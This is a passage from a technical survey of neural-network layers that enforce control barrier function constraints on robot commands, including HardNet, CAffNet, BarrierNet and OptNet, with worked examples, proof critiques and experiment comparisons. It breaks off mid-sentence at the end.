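To prove that at least one candidate survives whenever the rows are feasible, Zhao and colleagues use minimal faces, which are faces that contain no smaller face. If the polyhedron has corners, these are its minimal faces. If it has none, a minimal face is an entire line or plane, like the boundary of a half-space. In either case, any input that puts the defining rows at their limits is acceptable. The number of independent rows that define a minimal face equals the rank of A, which cannot exceed either m or n, so the subset is on CAffNet's list. Its candidate lies on the face whatever u and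 w are, because

A_γP_γ = A_γA_γ⁺b_γ = b_γ.

The last step holds because the equations A_γu = b_γ have a solution. Dependent or redundant rows cause no errors, because they add candidates and the check discards any that fail it.

With w = 0, CAffNet always returns the solution of the ordinary CBF-QP. The nearest acceptable input differs from the proposal by a non-negative combination of the rows at their limits, which can be written using at most n independent rows. The projection onto those rows is one of CAffNet's candidates, and no acceptable candidate can be nearer. Mestres and colleagues derive the same candidates from the optimality conditions of the quadratic program. They identify the right subset of rows from the signs of its multipliers instead of comparing distances. Their theorem assumes that the rows at their limits are independent.

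### How many subsets there are

The number of subsets is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, k) for k from 1 to min(m, n). The thirteen rows and two inputs of the unicycle experiment give 13 + 78 = 91 subsets, which is manageable. Zhao and colleagues bound the number by 2ᵐ − 1, but this bound is loose for most robots, because the number of subsets grows only as fast as mⁿ when the number of inputs is fixed.

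The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of outputs. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to solve optimisation problems with five variables, five inequalities and three equations. Each equation takes two rows, one for each direction, so there are eleven rows and 1,023 subsets. CAffNet solved 1,000 test problems in 1.3 s, while the conventional solver IPOPT took about 26 s. HardNet took 0.002 s but violated the equations slightly in nearly every case.

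Min and Azizan used a larger version of this problem, with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. HardNet needs one two-sided row per constraint, or 100 rows for 100 outputs, which is the most it can accept. It solved the test set in 7 ms without violations. CAffNet would need 150 one-sided rows and about 10⁴⁵ subsets. HardNet is therefore better suited to problems with many outputs and few independent constraints. CAffNet suits problems with few outputs and many constraints, which is the case for most robots with obstacles.

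Mestres and colleagues compared listing all the subsets with running a standard solver, on 500 random problems of each size. Listing was faster for problems with many inputs and few rows, and the solver was faster for problems with few inputs and many rows. So for a robot with two inputs and many obstacles, listing every subset may be slower than running a solver on the CBF-QP. The comparison solved each problem from scratch. During a run, the same rows usually stay at their limits from one step to the next, so Mestres and colleagues first test the subset from the previous step. In an aircraft simulation with 3,000 time steps, they had to search for a new subset only eight times.

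### The learned null-space term

When a subset has fewer independent rows than the input has components, many inputs put those rows at their limits. The term (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w moves the candidate among these inputs, and the matrix in front of w removes any part of w that would change the values of the selected rows. For the disc's row alone, the matrix keeps only the sideways component of w. The proposal (2, 0) has no sideways component, but with w = (0, 0.5) the candidate is (0.75, 0.5), so the enforcement layer makes the robot steer.

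This freedom makes the output jump. With only the disc's row and w = (0, 1), the proposal (0.75, 0) is acceptable, so CAffNet returns it unchanged. The proposal (0.76, 0) is just over the limit, so CAffNet returns (0.75, 1). A change of 1 cm/s in the proposal changes the sideways speed by 1 m/s. The size of the jump depends on w, not on how badly the proposal violates the row.

Zhao and colleagues attribute discontinuities to ties between candidates and to changes in which candidates are acceptable. The jump above occurs without a tie, since there is only one candidate. Multiplying w by the amount of the violation would remove the jump, because the term would then shrink to zero at the boundary. The output would still satisfy the row, since the proof holds for any w. With w = 0, a tie cannot cause a jump, because the nearest acceptable input is unique. Mestres and colleagues prove that the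 nearest-point controller is locally Lipschitz if the rows that hold with equality are linearly independent and all the functions involved are smooth. HardNet's formula is also continuous wherever A is continuous and has full row rank.

A jump does not violate the constraint rows, and the safety proof for CAffNet allows for it, but real motors cannot follow it exactly. It is unclear whether the null-space term is worth this drawback, because Zhao and colleagues ran no experiment comparing the trained layer with one in which w is fixed at zero.

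### CAffNet-Lite and a gap in its proof

Zhao and colleagues propose CAffNet-Lite, which considers fewer candidates by keeping only the subsets of size one and of the maximal size, min(m, n). If the maximal size is more than one, this leaves m + C(m, min(m, n)) subsets. In the five-variable optimisation problem, this reduced the number of subsets from 1,023 to 473. Training and test times fell by about 45%, and the objective value did not change.

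With two inputs, the only possible sizes are one and two, so CAffNet and CAffNet-Lite are the same method. Their identical mean costs in the single-integrator experiment therefore don't show that fewer candidates are enough. The methods first differ with three inputs. In a simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft, CAffNet-Lite trained and ran faster, but CAffNet reached a lower mean cost in the same number of training epochs.

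Zhao and colleagues state a lemma that CAffNet-Lite always has an acceptable candidate if the rows are feasible. Their proof assumes that min(m, n) rows define a minimal face. The correct number is the rank of A, which can be smaller. A small example, not taken from the paper, shows that the lemma fails in such a case. Take three inputs, the proposal (5, 5, 0), w = 0 and the rows

u₁ ≤ 0, u₂ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10.

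The maximal size is three, but the rank is two because no row involves u₃. CAffNet-Lite has four candidates:

| Rows in the subset | Candidate | Violated rows |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ ≤ 0 | (0, 5, 0) | u₂ ≤ 0 |
| u₂ ≤ 0 | (5, 0, 0) | u₁ ≤ 0 |
| u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10 | (5, 5, 0) | u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ 0 |
| All three | (3.33, 3.33, 0) | u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ 0 |

The three rows cannot all be at their limits at once, so the pseudoinverse returns a least-squares compromise in the last line. None of the candidates satisfies all three rows, so CAffNet-Lite has nothing to return. The full method also tries pairs of rows. Holding u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ 0 at their limits gives (0, 0, 0), which satisfies all three.

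The row u₁ + u₂ ≤ 10 is redundant, but including it can make CAffNet-Lite fail. Without it, the maximal size is two and CAffNet-Lite also finds (0, 0, 0). With it, the method still works for some values of w. For instance, if w₂ is −5 or lower, the candidate for u₁ ≤ 0 becomes acceptable. But the guarantee then depends on what the network has learned, so the method does not enforce the rows as hard constraints.

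The lemma holds when the rank of A equals min(m, n). Upper or lower limits on every input ensure this, because they give A rank n. Real actuators have such limits, so a designer who includes them in the rows can rely on CAffNet-Lite to return an acceptable input whenever one exists.

That input may still be poor. For example, if −10 ≤ u₃ ≤ 10 replaces the redundant row, and the proposal is still (5, 5, 0) with w = 0, the nearest acceptable input is (0, 0, 0), but finding it requires a pair of rows. The only acceptable candidates in CAffNet-Lite are (0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, −10), which are equally far from the proposal. The layer therefore moves u₃ from zero to one of its limits, and a tiny change in the proposal can switch it to the opposite limit.

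Zhao and colleagues rely on the null-space term to recover such points. They show that a single-row candidate reproduces CAffNet's output if w equals the difference between that output and the proposal, as w = (−5, −5, 0) does here. But if the network outputs w₂ = −4.99, the candidate for u₁ ≤ 0 has u₂ = 0.01, and the check discards it. If w₁ is similarly off, the candidate for u₂ ≤ 0 fails too, and the output returns to one of the distant corners. Even a small error in w therefore has to fall on the side that satisfies the constraints, and the network has to learn much of the projection that the layer was meant to supply.

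### What the approximation theorems promise

A layer could satisfy the rows and still be useless, for example by making a robot with no drift stand still at every state. Min and Azizan, and Zhao and colleagues, rule this out by proving that their layers preserve universal approximation. A class of networks universally approximates a class of functions if, for every function and every tolerance, some network matches the function to within that tolerance. Plain networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) can do this, with error measured on average, if they have enough layers of sufficient width. For a system with five state variables and two inputs, a width of six is sufficient.

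For HardNet, the theorem covers every target function in the class that satisfies the rows, on a closed and bounded set of states where A is continuous and has full row rank. The proof bounds how much the layer can magnify an error. Let u* be the target's output at some state and u the plain network's output. Since Au* ≤ b, the excess of u in any row is at most the size of that row's entry in A(u − u*). The length of the correction is therefore at most ‖A⁺‖‖A‖‖u − u*‖. Allowing for both lower and upper limits gives

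‖u* − P(u)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖)‖u* − u‖.

The factor in brackets has a finite maximum on the set of states in the theorem, so a plain network that is close enough to the target stays close to it after the correction.

The product ‖A⁺‖‖A‖ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of A, and it grows without limit as the rows approach linear dependence. The factor is about 9.5 for the disc and the wall, and about 290 for the two nearly aligned discs. The actual error for the two discs can also be large. If the target is (0.75, 0.5), the proposal (2, 0.5) is off by 1.25 and HardNet's output is off by 62.5, which is 50 times as much.

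The theorem still holds in such cases, but the plain network may need to be extremely accurate for the bound to be useful. The theorem does not apply at states where the rows are dependent, as they are at some positions in HardNet's unicycle experiment.

Min and Azizan prove that nearest-point projection onto any convex set of acceptable outputs never increases the error. If the proposal is unacceptable, the triangle formed by the proposal, its projection and the target has an angle of at least 90° at the projection. The side from the proposal to the target is therefore the longest, so the projection is at least as close to the target as the proposal was.

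Zhao and colleagues' proof of universal approximation for CAffNet does not assume full row rank, but it has a gap because it compares the output with a candidate that they have not shown to be acceptable. Near a sharp corner, that candidate can violate another row. The result still holds, because setting the network's last layer to zero makes it output exactly w = 0. CAffNet then returns the nearest acceptable input, so Min and Azizan's triangle argument applies. CAffNet therefore does not need the null-space term for universal approximation.

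The theorems cover only target policies that satisfy the rows. If the gain is too small, a good and safe policy may violate the rows, and no network with this layer can reproduce it. A bound on the average error still allows large errors in small regions of the state space. The version for continuous functions bounds the error at every state, which rules this out.

Most importantly, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume the network can be as large as the tolerance requires, whereas the feedforward networks in the unicycle experiments have three hidden layers of 200 neurons. Zhao and colleagues trained their networks from 300 starting states. The output satisfies the rows whenever they are feasible, regardless of how training turns out, but the theorems do not establish how well the robot will perform its task.

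## Enforcing the rows by solving an optimisation problem inside the network

HardNet's formula limits the number of rows, and CAffNet has to try many subsets of them. A numerical solver for the CBF-QP accepts any number of rows without a list of subsets. It can also serve as the last layer of a network, but training then requires the derivative of the solution with respect to the network's output. Recording and differentiating every step of the solver would take a lot of memory. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, showed how to compute the exact derivative from the solution alone.

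### Differentiating the solution

An OptNet layer solves a quadratic program whose objective and constraints can depend on earlier layers. The forward pass runs the solver. The backward pass differentiates the program's optimality conditions, which the solution satisfies however the solver found it. This gives a linear system for how the solution changes when the objective and constraints change.

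With one row, and with u₀ for the proposal and u for the output, the program is

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to a·u ≤ b.

Its optimality conditions are

u − u₀ + λa = 0 and λ(a·u − b) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and a·u ≤ b.

The product λa is the correction that the layer subtracts from the proposal. If λ is positive, the row is active, meaning that a·u = b. For small changes du₀ and db, the conditions then give

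du − du₀ + a dλ = 0 and a·du = db.

Taking the dot product of the first equation with a and substituting the second gives dλ = (a·du₀ − db)/‖a‖², so

du = (I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²) du₀ + (a/‖a‖²) db.

The matrix in front of du₀ removes the part of the change that points along a. With the disc's row, 4u₁ ≤ 3, the proposal (2, 0.5) gives the output (0.75, 0.5). A small change in the proposed sideways speed changes the output by the same amount, but a small change in the proposed forward speed has no effect, so the loss gives the network no information about which forward speed to propose. When two independent rows are active and there are two inputs, the output is fixed at the corner where their boundaries meet, and no gradient passes back through the proposal.

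The second term is still useful for training because b contains the gain. With α(h) = ch and h = 3, the row is 4u₁ ≤ 3c, and the output's forward speed rises by 0.75 m/s per unit of c. Training can therefore adjust the gain at the states where the proposal has lost its influence.

If the row is inactive, λ is zero and du = du₀. If the proposal lies exactly on the limit, the derivative depends on the direction of the change, and the linear system has no unique solution. The same happens when two active rows are linearly dependent. An inactive redundant row causes no problem.

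Training requires solving many optimisation problems at once, but the standard commercial solvers of the time handled them one by one. Amos and Kolter wrote a solver that processes a whole batch on a graphics processor, more than 100 times faster than those solvers. It factorises a matrix to find the solution and reuses the factors to compute the derivative, so the backward pass adds almost no computation.

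### BarrierNet

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, combined an OptNet layer with higher-order barriers. Their layer solves

minimise ½uᵀHu + Fᵀu over u, subject to the barrier rows and the input limits.

The earlier layers can supply F, H and the gains in the barrier rows. If H is the identity matrix, the proposal is −F. Other choices of H determine which input the layer corrects most. For example, with the row u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and the proposal (1, 1), equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), while a weight of 4 on u₁ and 1 on u₂ gives (0.8, 0.2).

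The gains enter through the higher-order chain. For relative degree two and linear gain functions, the chain is

ψ₁ = dh/dt + p₁(z)h, and the controller enforces dψ₁/dt + p₂(z)ψ₁ ≥ 0,

where p₁ and p₂ are positive network outputs and z is the network's input. Xiao and colleagues state that the system is safe if these gains are Lipschitz continuous. The proof also relies on a starting state where h and ψ₁ are non-negative, and on the program having a solution. Tight input limits can prevent the latter, which is the problem that the feasibility-aware version tries to avoid.

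The experiments also leave out a term that the theorem needs. Written out, the enforced condition is

d²h/dt² + (p₁ + p₂)dh/dt + (dp₁/dt + p₁p₂)h ≥ 0,

and Xiao and colleagues set dp₁/dt to zero. This matters if p₁ falls quickly. Suppose h = 1 and is falling at 10 per second, which p₁ = 10 just allows. If p₁ then drops sharply to 1, with p₂ also equal to 1, a controller that only just satisfies the shortened condition gives h(t) = (1 − 9t)e^(−t). This reaches zero after 0.11 s, and the system leaves the safe set. Including the missing term would force the controller to brake while p₁ was falling.

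The first experiment simulated cars merging from two lanes, each of which had to stay at least 1.8 s behind the car in front. The network learned to imitate an optimal controller that needed 30 s of computation, but it produced commands in under 0.01 s. The optimal trajectory stays at the 1.8 s limit from about 6 s onwards, and in that stretch the gap under BarrierNet sometimes dipped slightly below the limit because the layer enforces the row only at sampling instants. When the networks instead imitated a more cautious controller, all ten trained BarrierNets kept the gap within the limit, whereas plain networks sometimes did not.

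In the second experiment, a unicycle steered by turn rate and acceleration had to pass a round obstacle with a radius of 6 m. The training data were 100 trajectories from a conventional barrier controller. BarrierNet followed them more closely than a network with a fixed-gain CBF-QP, which started to restrict the robot too early. The plain network hit the obstacle. With larger obstacles at test time, both filtered controllers still avoided a collision and the plain network did not. The test with larger obstacles is weak evidence about the plain network, though, because that network received only the robot's state and destination, while the filters received the new radius through h. A third test, with a robot moving in three dimensions around a rounded cube, also ended without a collision.

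In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the layer on a full-size car. A network received camera images, estimated the positions of the car and any obstacles, and passed these estimates to a BarrierNet layer that output acceleration and steering rate. The car followed its lane and avoided parked vehicles and virtual ones added to the camera images. The rows used the estimated positions, so a wrong estimate could lead to an unsafe command that still satisfied every row.

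Later work has tried to reduce the computation BarrierNet needs. Zhao and colleagues describe its training as complex and computationally demanding, and note that it still has to solve a quadratic program at run time. CAffNet learns the gain without solving a quadratic program, but the time saved in their single-integrator experiment was modest. The test took 11.3 s with CAffNet and 13.3 to 14.5 s with the various quadratic programs. HardNet took 7.0 s and a plain network 0.4 s, but both violated constraints. The comparison did not include BarrierNet.

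### Training through the filter with hundreds of inputs

Training on whole trajectories greatly increases the computation the layer requires. With 32 trajectories of 50 steps each, one update of the weights requires solutions and derivatives for 1,600 quadratic programs. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (July 2026), Li, Kan and colleagues present a method that computes both with less work. They report that earlier methods of this kind typically handled at most 16 state variables, whereas their own method trained controllers for up to 1,200.

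The method first gives each row a slack s = b − Au, which turns the constraints into two simpler requirements, s ≥ 0 and Au + s = b. Clipping negative slacks to zero satisfies the first, and a formula gives the nearest point that satisfies the second. The Davis–Yin splitting algorithm combines these two operations with a small step towards the proposal, and repeats them until the result stops changing. The final u solves the CBF-QP.

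If T denotes one iteration and y = (u, s), the solution satisfies y = T(y). Its exact derivative with respect to the network weights θ is

dy/dθ = (I − ∂T/∂y)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ.

Inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues replace the inverse with the identity matrix, a technique called Jacobian-free backpropagation. In practice, the program runs the iterations without recording them, applies T once more and differentiates only that last step.

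The quality of the approximation is easy to check for one row. Differentiating the last step with respect to the proposal gives

ζ(I − aaᵀ/(1 + ‖a‖²)),

where ζ is the algorithm's step size, 0.5 in the experiments. For the disc's row, this multiplies a change in the forward speed by 0.03 and a change in the sideways speed by 0.5. The exact factors are 0 and 1 when the row is active. Apart from the overall scale, which the learning rate can absorb, the two nearly agree. However, the approximate factors are the same when the row is inactive, and the exact ones are then both 1. The network therefore learns little about forward speed even where the row does not restrict it. For one step and one row, the approximate gradient never points uphill, but it can be far from the steepest direction.

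Li and colleagues prove that training with this gradient approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the weights improves the cost to first order. The proof assumes that A has full row rank at every state, that the network's derivatives are well conditioned and that the gradients do not vary too much between trajectories. It covers idealised training with infinitely small steps, not the optimiser they used. Some of the robots in their experiments have two inputs and three rows, so A cannot have full row rank. Training still worked, so the rank condition is not necessary in practice, but the theorem does not explain why training succeeded without it.

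The experiments compared the method with differentiating every iteration and with CVXPY Layers, a software package that, like OptNet, differentiates the optimality conditions. Each cell gives the running cost, which mostly measures control effort, then the final cost, which measures distance from the targets.

| Task | States / inputs | Approximate gradient | Every iteration | CVXPY Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
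| 50 single integrators | 150 / 150 | 82.3 / 0.75 | 117.7 / 15.0 | 75.9 / 0.13 |
| 6 double integrators | 24 / 12 | 5.2 / 0.013 | 5.9 / 0.11 | 5.5 / 0.0006 |
| 5 quadcopters | 60 / 20 | 23.1 / 0.12 | 23.8 / 0.07 | 25.4 / 0.03, with slack |
| 30 quadcopters | 360 / 120 | 172 / 0.18 | 174 / 0.89 | failed |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200 / 400 | 795 / 1.7 | failed | failed |

CVXPY Layers brought the robots closer to their targets in the cases where it worked, so the exact derivative has some value. But only the approximate gradient worked at every size. With 100 quadcopters, it used 2.0 GB of graphics memory, while both alternatives exceeded the 16 GB limit. For the 50 single integrators, CVXPY Layers used less memory than the approximate gradient.

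The largest problems are easier than their size suggests because each row concerns one robot and one obstacle, and no row prevents collisions between robots. The program with 400 inputs therefore splits into 100 separate programs, each with four inputs and three rows. CAffNet would need only seven subsets for each. The costs are also sums over the individual robots, so the robots don't need to coordinate. Adding rows that prevent collisions between robots would couple the inputs and make the test stronger.

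### What holds when the iterations stop

An iterative solver may stop before its result satisfies the rows. Li and colleagues stopped theirs when the change between iterations fell below 0.005, or after 5,000 iterations. The barrier values stayed positive in their tests, but a command taken before the algorithm converges can slightly violate a row.

Three other iterative layers also do not guarantee that every inequality holds after a fixed number of steps. In DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced in 2021, the network predicts some of the output variables and the layer solves the equality constraints for the rest. The layer then takes gradient steps to reduce the violation of the inequalities. If the equalities are linear, they hold after every step. FSNet, from 2025, starts from the network's output and minimises a measure of the total violation. Πnet, also from 2025, approaches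 the nearest acceptable output with a splitting algorithm related to Davis–Yin. FSNet and Πnet can both satisfy the constraints to within a small tolerance.

For example, the command (2, 0.5) violates the disc's row by 5. Each gradient step of size 0.01 on the squared violation multiplies the violation by 0.68, so after ten steps it is 0.11. The command gets steadily closer to the limit but never reaches it. A designer can compensate by enforcing a slightly tighter row, such as 4u₁ ≤ 2.8. Ten steps then bring 4u₁ down to 2.91, which satisfies the original row. But a proposal with a larger violation would need more steps, so a fixed number is enough only if the designer can bound the initial violation.

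*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) avoids iterations by taking a weighted average of the outputs of two networks. One is trained for accuracy and the other to satisfy the constraints for every possible input. Because the acceptable outputs form a convex set, enough weight on the safe output always gives an acceptable average. But the average can change the first network's output more than the row requires. In the disc example, if the safe output is zero velocity, the smallest sufficient weight on it gives (0.75, 0.19), which reduces the sideways speed as well.

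### A polynomial layer whose every step is acceptable

In November 2026, a group in Darmstadt published a layer that starts inside the acceptable set and never leaves it. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, assume that the acceptable inputs form a single ellipsoid with centre v. Its shape is given by a matrix M, and

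r(u)² = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v)

must be at most 1. The layer starts at v and repeats the update

u ← u − γ[(u − u₀) + 2μ r(u)^(2k−2) M(u − v)]

a fixed number of times. The first term in the brackets moves u towards the proposal u₀. The second moves it back towards the centre, and a larger exponent k concentrates this effect near the boundary. The update uses only additions and multiplications once the layer has chosen the coefficients.

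If λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, every step stays in the ellipsoid as long as

μ ≥ max(0, r(u₀) − 1)/(2λ_min) and 0 < γ ≤ 1/(1 + (4k − 2)μλ_max).

The condition on μ makes the inward movement at the boundary at least as strong as the outward movement, and the condition on γ keeps the steps short enough not to overshoot.

For a circle, the first step gives the exact answer. With a unit circle around the origin and the proposal (3, 4), r(u₀) = 5, μ = 2 and, for k = 1, γ = 0.2. The update gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the nearest point on the circle. A long, thin ellipse is much harder. If its half-widths are 2 and 0.5 and the proposal is (3, 0), the nearest acceptable input is (2, 0). The same rule gives μ = 1 and γ = 1/9, and the first step reaches only (0.33, 0). With k rising by one at each step, the proven bound on the squared error eventually shrinks like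 N^(−1/8), where N is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many steps. Findeisen and colleagues found that the error was still falling slowly after 100 steps for proposals this far outside their ellipses.

The layer cannot take a stack of rows, but a sampled system with a quadratic barrier can produce an ellipsoid of allowed inputs, because the next state is affine in the input. In the main experiment, a simulated drone had to fly through a maze. A planner with a map covered the route with overlapping ellipsoidal cells of positions and velocities, and the layer allowed only accelerations that kept the next state in the current cell. A further velocity condition kept the whole path between two samples inside the mapped free space. As long as the drone moves as the model predicts, this prevents the kind of violation between samples that let BarrierNet's time gap fall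 below its limit.

The network received 32 laser range measurements, the drone's velocity and directions from the planner. It learned from about 83,000 actions of a predictive controller with access to the map. Its layer used ten steps. Findeisen and colleagues trained the network on datasets of three sizes and flew each version 108 times in unseen narrow mazes. With the layer active, the drone never touched a wall. It reached its goal in 102, 90 and 96 flights and ran out of time in the others. Bypassing the layer in the network trained on the smallest dataset led to six collisions.

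The layer also prevented collisions before any training, whereas every flight without it hit a wall, but the untrained drone never reached a goal. In a test with wind gusts, some flights left their cell even though every acceleration was acceptable, because the guarantee assumes that the drone follows its nominal motion.

Most proposals that needed correction lay just outside the ellipse. After ten steps, they were on average 0.1 m/s² from the exact projection, compared with 1.4 m/s² after one. A version with fixed coefficients, chosen to cover every output the network could produce, was so conservative that every flight ran out of time.

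The network and its layer took 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for the predictive controller. An earlier version with the same architecture, compiled for a small microcontroller, used about 36 KiB of flash memory and less than 5 KiB of working memory. These figures exclude the route planner.

### Universal formulas and smooth approximations

The output of a CBF-QP has a kink wherever a row becomes active. Some control methods need to differentiate the controller, and abrupt changes can make a digital controller chatter. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, propose a controller that satisfies any number of rows strictly and has no kinks. At each state it minimises

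J(u) = Σᵢ (‖aᵢ‖² + ‖u‖²)/(2(bᵢ − aᵢ·u))

over the inputs that satisfy every row strictly. Each denominator approaches zero as the input approaches the limit of its row, so J grows without bound there and the minimum lies inside. J is strictly convex, so the minimum is unique, and it varies smoothly with the coefficients of the rows.

For a single input and a single row, the minimum has a closed form,

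u = (b − √(b² + a⁴))/a,

which is the universal formula that Sontag published in 1989 for stabilising a system. The price of smoothness is extra caution. For the row 4u ≤ 3, the formula gives u = −3.3, so the robot backs away from the disc at 3.3 m/s although standing still is acceptable. The result also depends on the row's scaling. Dividing the row by 4 gives u ≤ 0.75, which has the same meaning, but the formula now gives −0.5. There is no nominal controller in J, so the task has to enter as another row, for example one that makes the distance to the goal decrease.

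With several rows, the minimiser of J has no closed form, and computing it at every time step is slow. Mestres and colleagues therefore train a network to approximate it. The network takes the coefficients of the rows as input instead of the state, so it works for any system with the same number of control inputs and rows, or fewer. Rescaling the coefficients keeps the training data within a bounded set. With smooth activation functions the approximate controller is smooth, but it is not guaranteed to satisfy the rows. Adding a projection such as HardNet's restores the guarantee, but the controller is then no longer smooth. Mestres and colleagues leave open how to build a network that is smooth, satisfies hard constraints and can approximate any suitable controller.

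In a simulation of a velocity-controlled robot with three obstacles, the approximate controller avoided the obstacles in every run shown but stopped near the goal instead of at it. The exact minimiser and HardNet both reached the goal. Computing one command took 0.05 ms with the network, 0.2 ms with HardNet and 1.7 ms with a quadratic program. The exact minimiser took 4.7 ms, even when the network supplied its starting point. The quadratic program has only two variables, so much of its time is probably overhead from the Python library that sets it up. With ten inputs and ten rows, the network took 0.68 ms and HardNet 0.82 ms, so HardNet's guarantee added little time.

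### How the methods compare

The table assumes that the constraints are feasible, strictly so for the universal formula, and ignores rounding errors.

| Method | Guarantee | Rows allowed | Smoothness | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Exact | At most one per input, all independent | Continuous, with kinks | One formula |
| CAffNet | Exact | Any number | Can jump | One candidate per subset of rows |
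| BarrierNet | Within solver tolerance | Any number, fixed before training | Kinks; continuous if active rows are independent | One quadratic program |
| Davis–Yin layer | Within solver tolerance | Any number; independent for the convergence proof | Same as the quadratic program | Up to thousands of cheap iterations |
| DC3, FSNet, Πnet | Inequalities only in the limit | Any number | Generally has kinks | A chosen number of iterations |
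| Polynomial layer | Exact after every step | One ellipsoid instead of rows | Smooth with fixed coefficients, otherwise has kinks | A fixed number of steps |
| Universal formula | Strict | Any number | Smooth | Minimising a convex function |
| Network approximation of the formula | None | Up to the number in training | Smooth | One network evaluation |

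## Training with the constraint in place or adding it afterwards

An enforcement layer's output satisfies the barrier conditions whatever the network's weights are, so an engineer can attach the layer before or after training. Some engineers use a filter during training and then remove it.

| Arrangement | Training | Deployment | Are the rows guaranteed on the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later enforcement | Without the layer | With the layer | Yes |
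| Joint enforcement | Through the layer | With the layer | Yes |
| Training-only filtering | With a filter | Without a filter | No |

The safety guarantee depends only on what runs at deployment, and it still requires valid barriers and feasible constraints. Training with the layer in place affects how well the robot performs its task and, if the engineer later removes the layer, how often the policy satisfies the constraints by itself.

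### How enforcement blocks the gradient

In joint enforcement, the gradient of the loss has to pass back through the layer to reach the network. For HardNet's formula, Min and Azizan give the derivative of the output with respect to the proposal as

J = I − A⁺VA,

where V is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each row that the proposal violates and a 0 for each row that it satisfies. Because AA⁺ is the identity, multiplying J by a row aᵢ gives zero if the proposal violates that row and aᵢ if it does not.

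Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. It can be written as a combination of the rows plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them:

g = c₁a₁ + … + c_m a_m + g_⊥.

The gradient with respect to the proposal is Jᵀg, which is the same sum without the terms for the violated rows.

For example, if the disc's row is 4u₁ ≤ 3 and the wall's row is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, the proposal (2, −1.5) violates only the disc's row. The loss gradient at HardNet's output, (g₁, g₂), equals (g₁ − g₂)/4 · (4, 0) + g₂ · (1, 1). HardNet drops the first term and passes back (g₂, g₂), which contains no information about which forward speed would lower the loss. The proposed forward speed still receives a gradient because HardNet keeps u₁ + u₂ fixed, so changing the proposed forward speed changes the corrected sideways speed by the same amount. A nearest-point layer would pass back (0, g₂).

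The whole gradient vanishes when g is a linear combination of the violated rows. If the proposal violates both rows, as (2, −0.9) does, every g is such a combination, because two independent rows span the plane. HardNet then returns the same corner, (0.75, 0.25), for all nearby proposals. Min and Azizan note that J cannot be zero when there are fewer rows than outputs, but their unicycle has two rows and two outputs.

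A vanishing gradient is harmless if the best acceptable output lies on the limit and the layer already returns it. It is a problem if moving the output from the limit further into the acceptable set would lower the loss, because a small change in the proposal cannot move the output that way while the proposal is still outside the set.

Min and Azizan demonstrate the problem on a small network whose second output must not exceed 0.9. They trained it on a single data point with the target (−0.5, 0.5), starting from weights that violated the limit. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient vanished while the second output was still held at 0.9. Training on two data points at the same rate solved the problem, and so did training on one point at a rate of 0.1.

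The second data point helps because both points share the same weights, so an update that lowers the loss at one also changes the proposal at the other and may bring it back inside the limit. A larger step can have the same effect. Neither remedy is certain to work, but in a large batch the gradients are unlikely to all vanish at once.

Min and Azizan also propose a warm start, in which the network first trains without the layer, using a loss that penalises constraint violations. The penalty pushes violating outputs towards the constraint boundary, so fewer outputs violate the constraint when the layer is switched on. They used a warm start of 100 epochs for their 100-variable optimisation problem but none for the unicycle. During the warm start, the network's outputs are not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, which matters if training takes place on a real robot.

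A designer can also keep a penalty on the correction to the network's proposal throughout training. For a nearest-point layer P and a proposal u₀, the penalty ½‖u₀ − P(u₀)‖² has gradient u₀ − P(u₀) with respect to u₀. If the disc's row is the only constraint and the proposal is (2, 0.5), this gradient is (1.25, 0), so training lowers the proposed forward speed, which the task loss alone could not do.

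### Resting points that a filter creates

Adding the constraint after training avoids blocked gradients, but the filtered robot follows different trajectories from the ones used in training. It may stop short of its goal.

Suppose the velocity-controlled robot has its goal at (3, 0), behind the unit disc, and the nominal controller commands a velocity proportional to the vector from the robot to the goal. The filter creates a resting point wherever it turns a nonzero command into zero velocity. At such a point, the constraint −∇h·u ≤ α(h) must hold with equality at u = 0, so α(h) = 0 and the robot is on the boundary. The filter changes the command only along ∇h, so the nominal command must also point straight into the obstacle, which happens here at (−1, 0).

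The nominal controller determines whether robots collect there. When a robot is on the disc's edge at a small angle φ (in radians) from the axis, the filter removes the inward part of the command and leaves the part along the edge. If both gains are 1 per second, the robot moves away from the axis at about 3φ m/s and goes round the disc. With the sideways gain raised to 5 per second, it moves back towards the axis at about φ m/s. The resting point is then stable, and robots from a whole region of starting positions end up there. Without the obstacle, the robot would reach the goal under either controller.

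Changing the filter can also remove the trap. If the quadratic program gives sideways changes half the weight of forward ones, the robot with the sideways gain of 5 again moves away from the axis at about 3φ m/s. The gain function α is zero on the boundary, so it does not affect the direction of this motion.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (April 2026) proposed tuning the controller and the filter together in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Their method covers linear systems with a linear nominal controller. It adjusts the controller's gains, the weights in the quadratic program and the slope of α to minimise the distance from the goal along simulated trajectories. Each update must satisfy a stability condition, so if the first nominal controller is stable without the filter, all the later ones are too.

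The three tests used a velocity-controlled robot in the plane, with 512 random starting positions per update:

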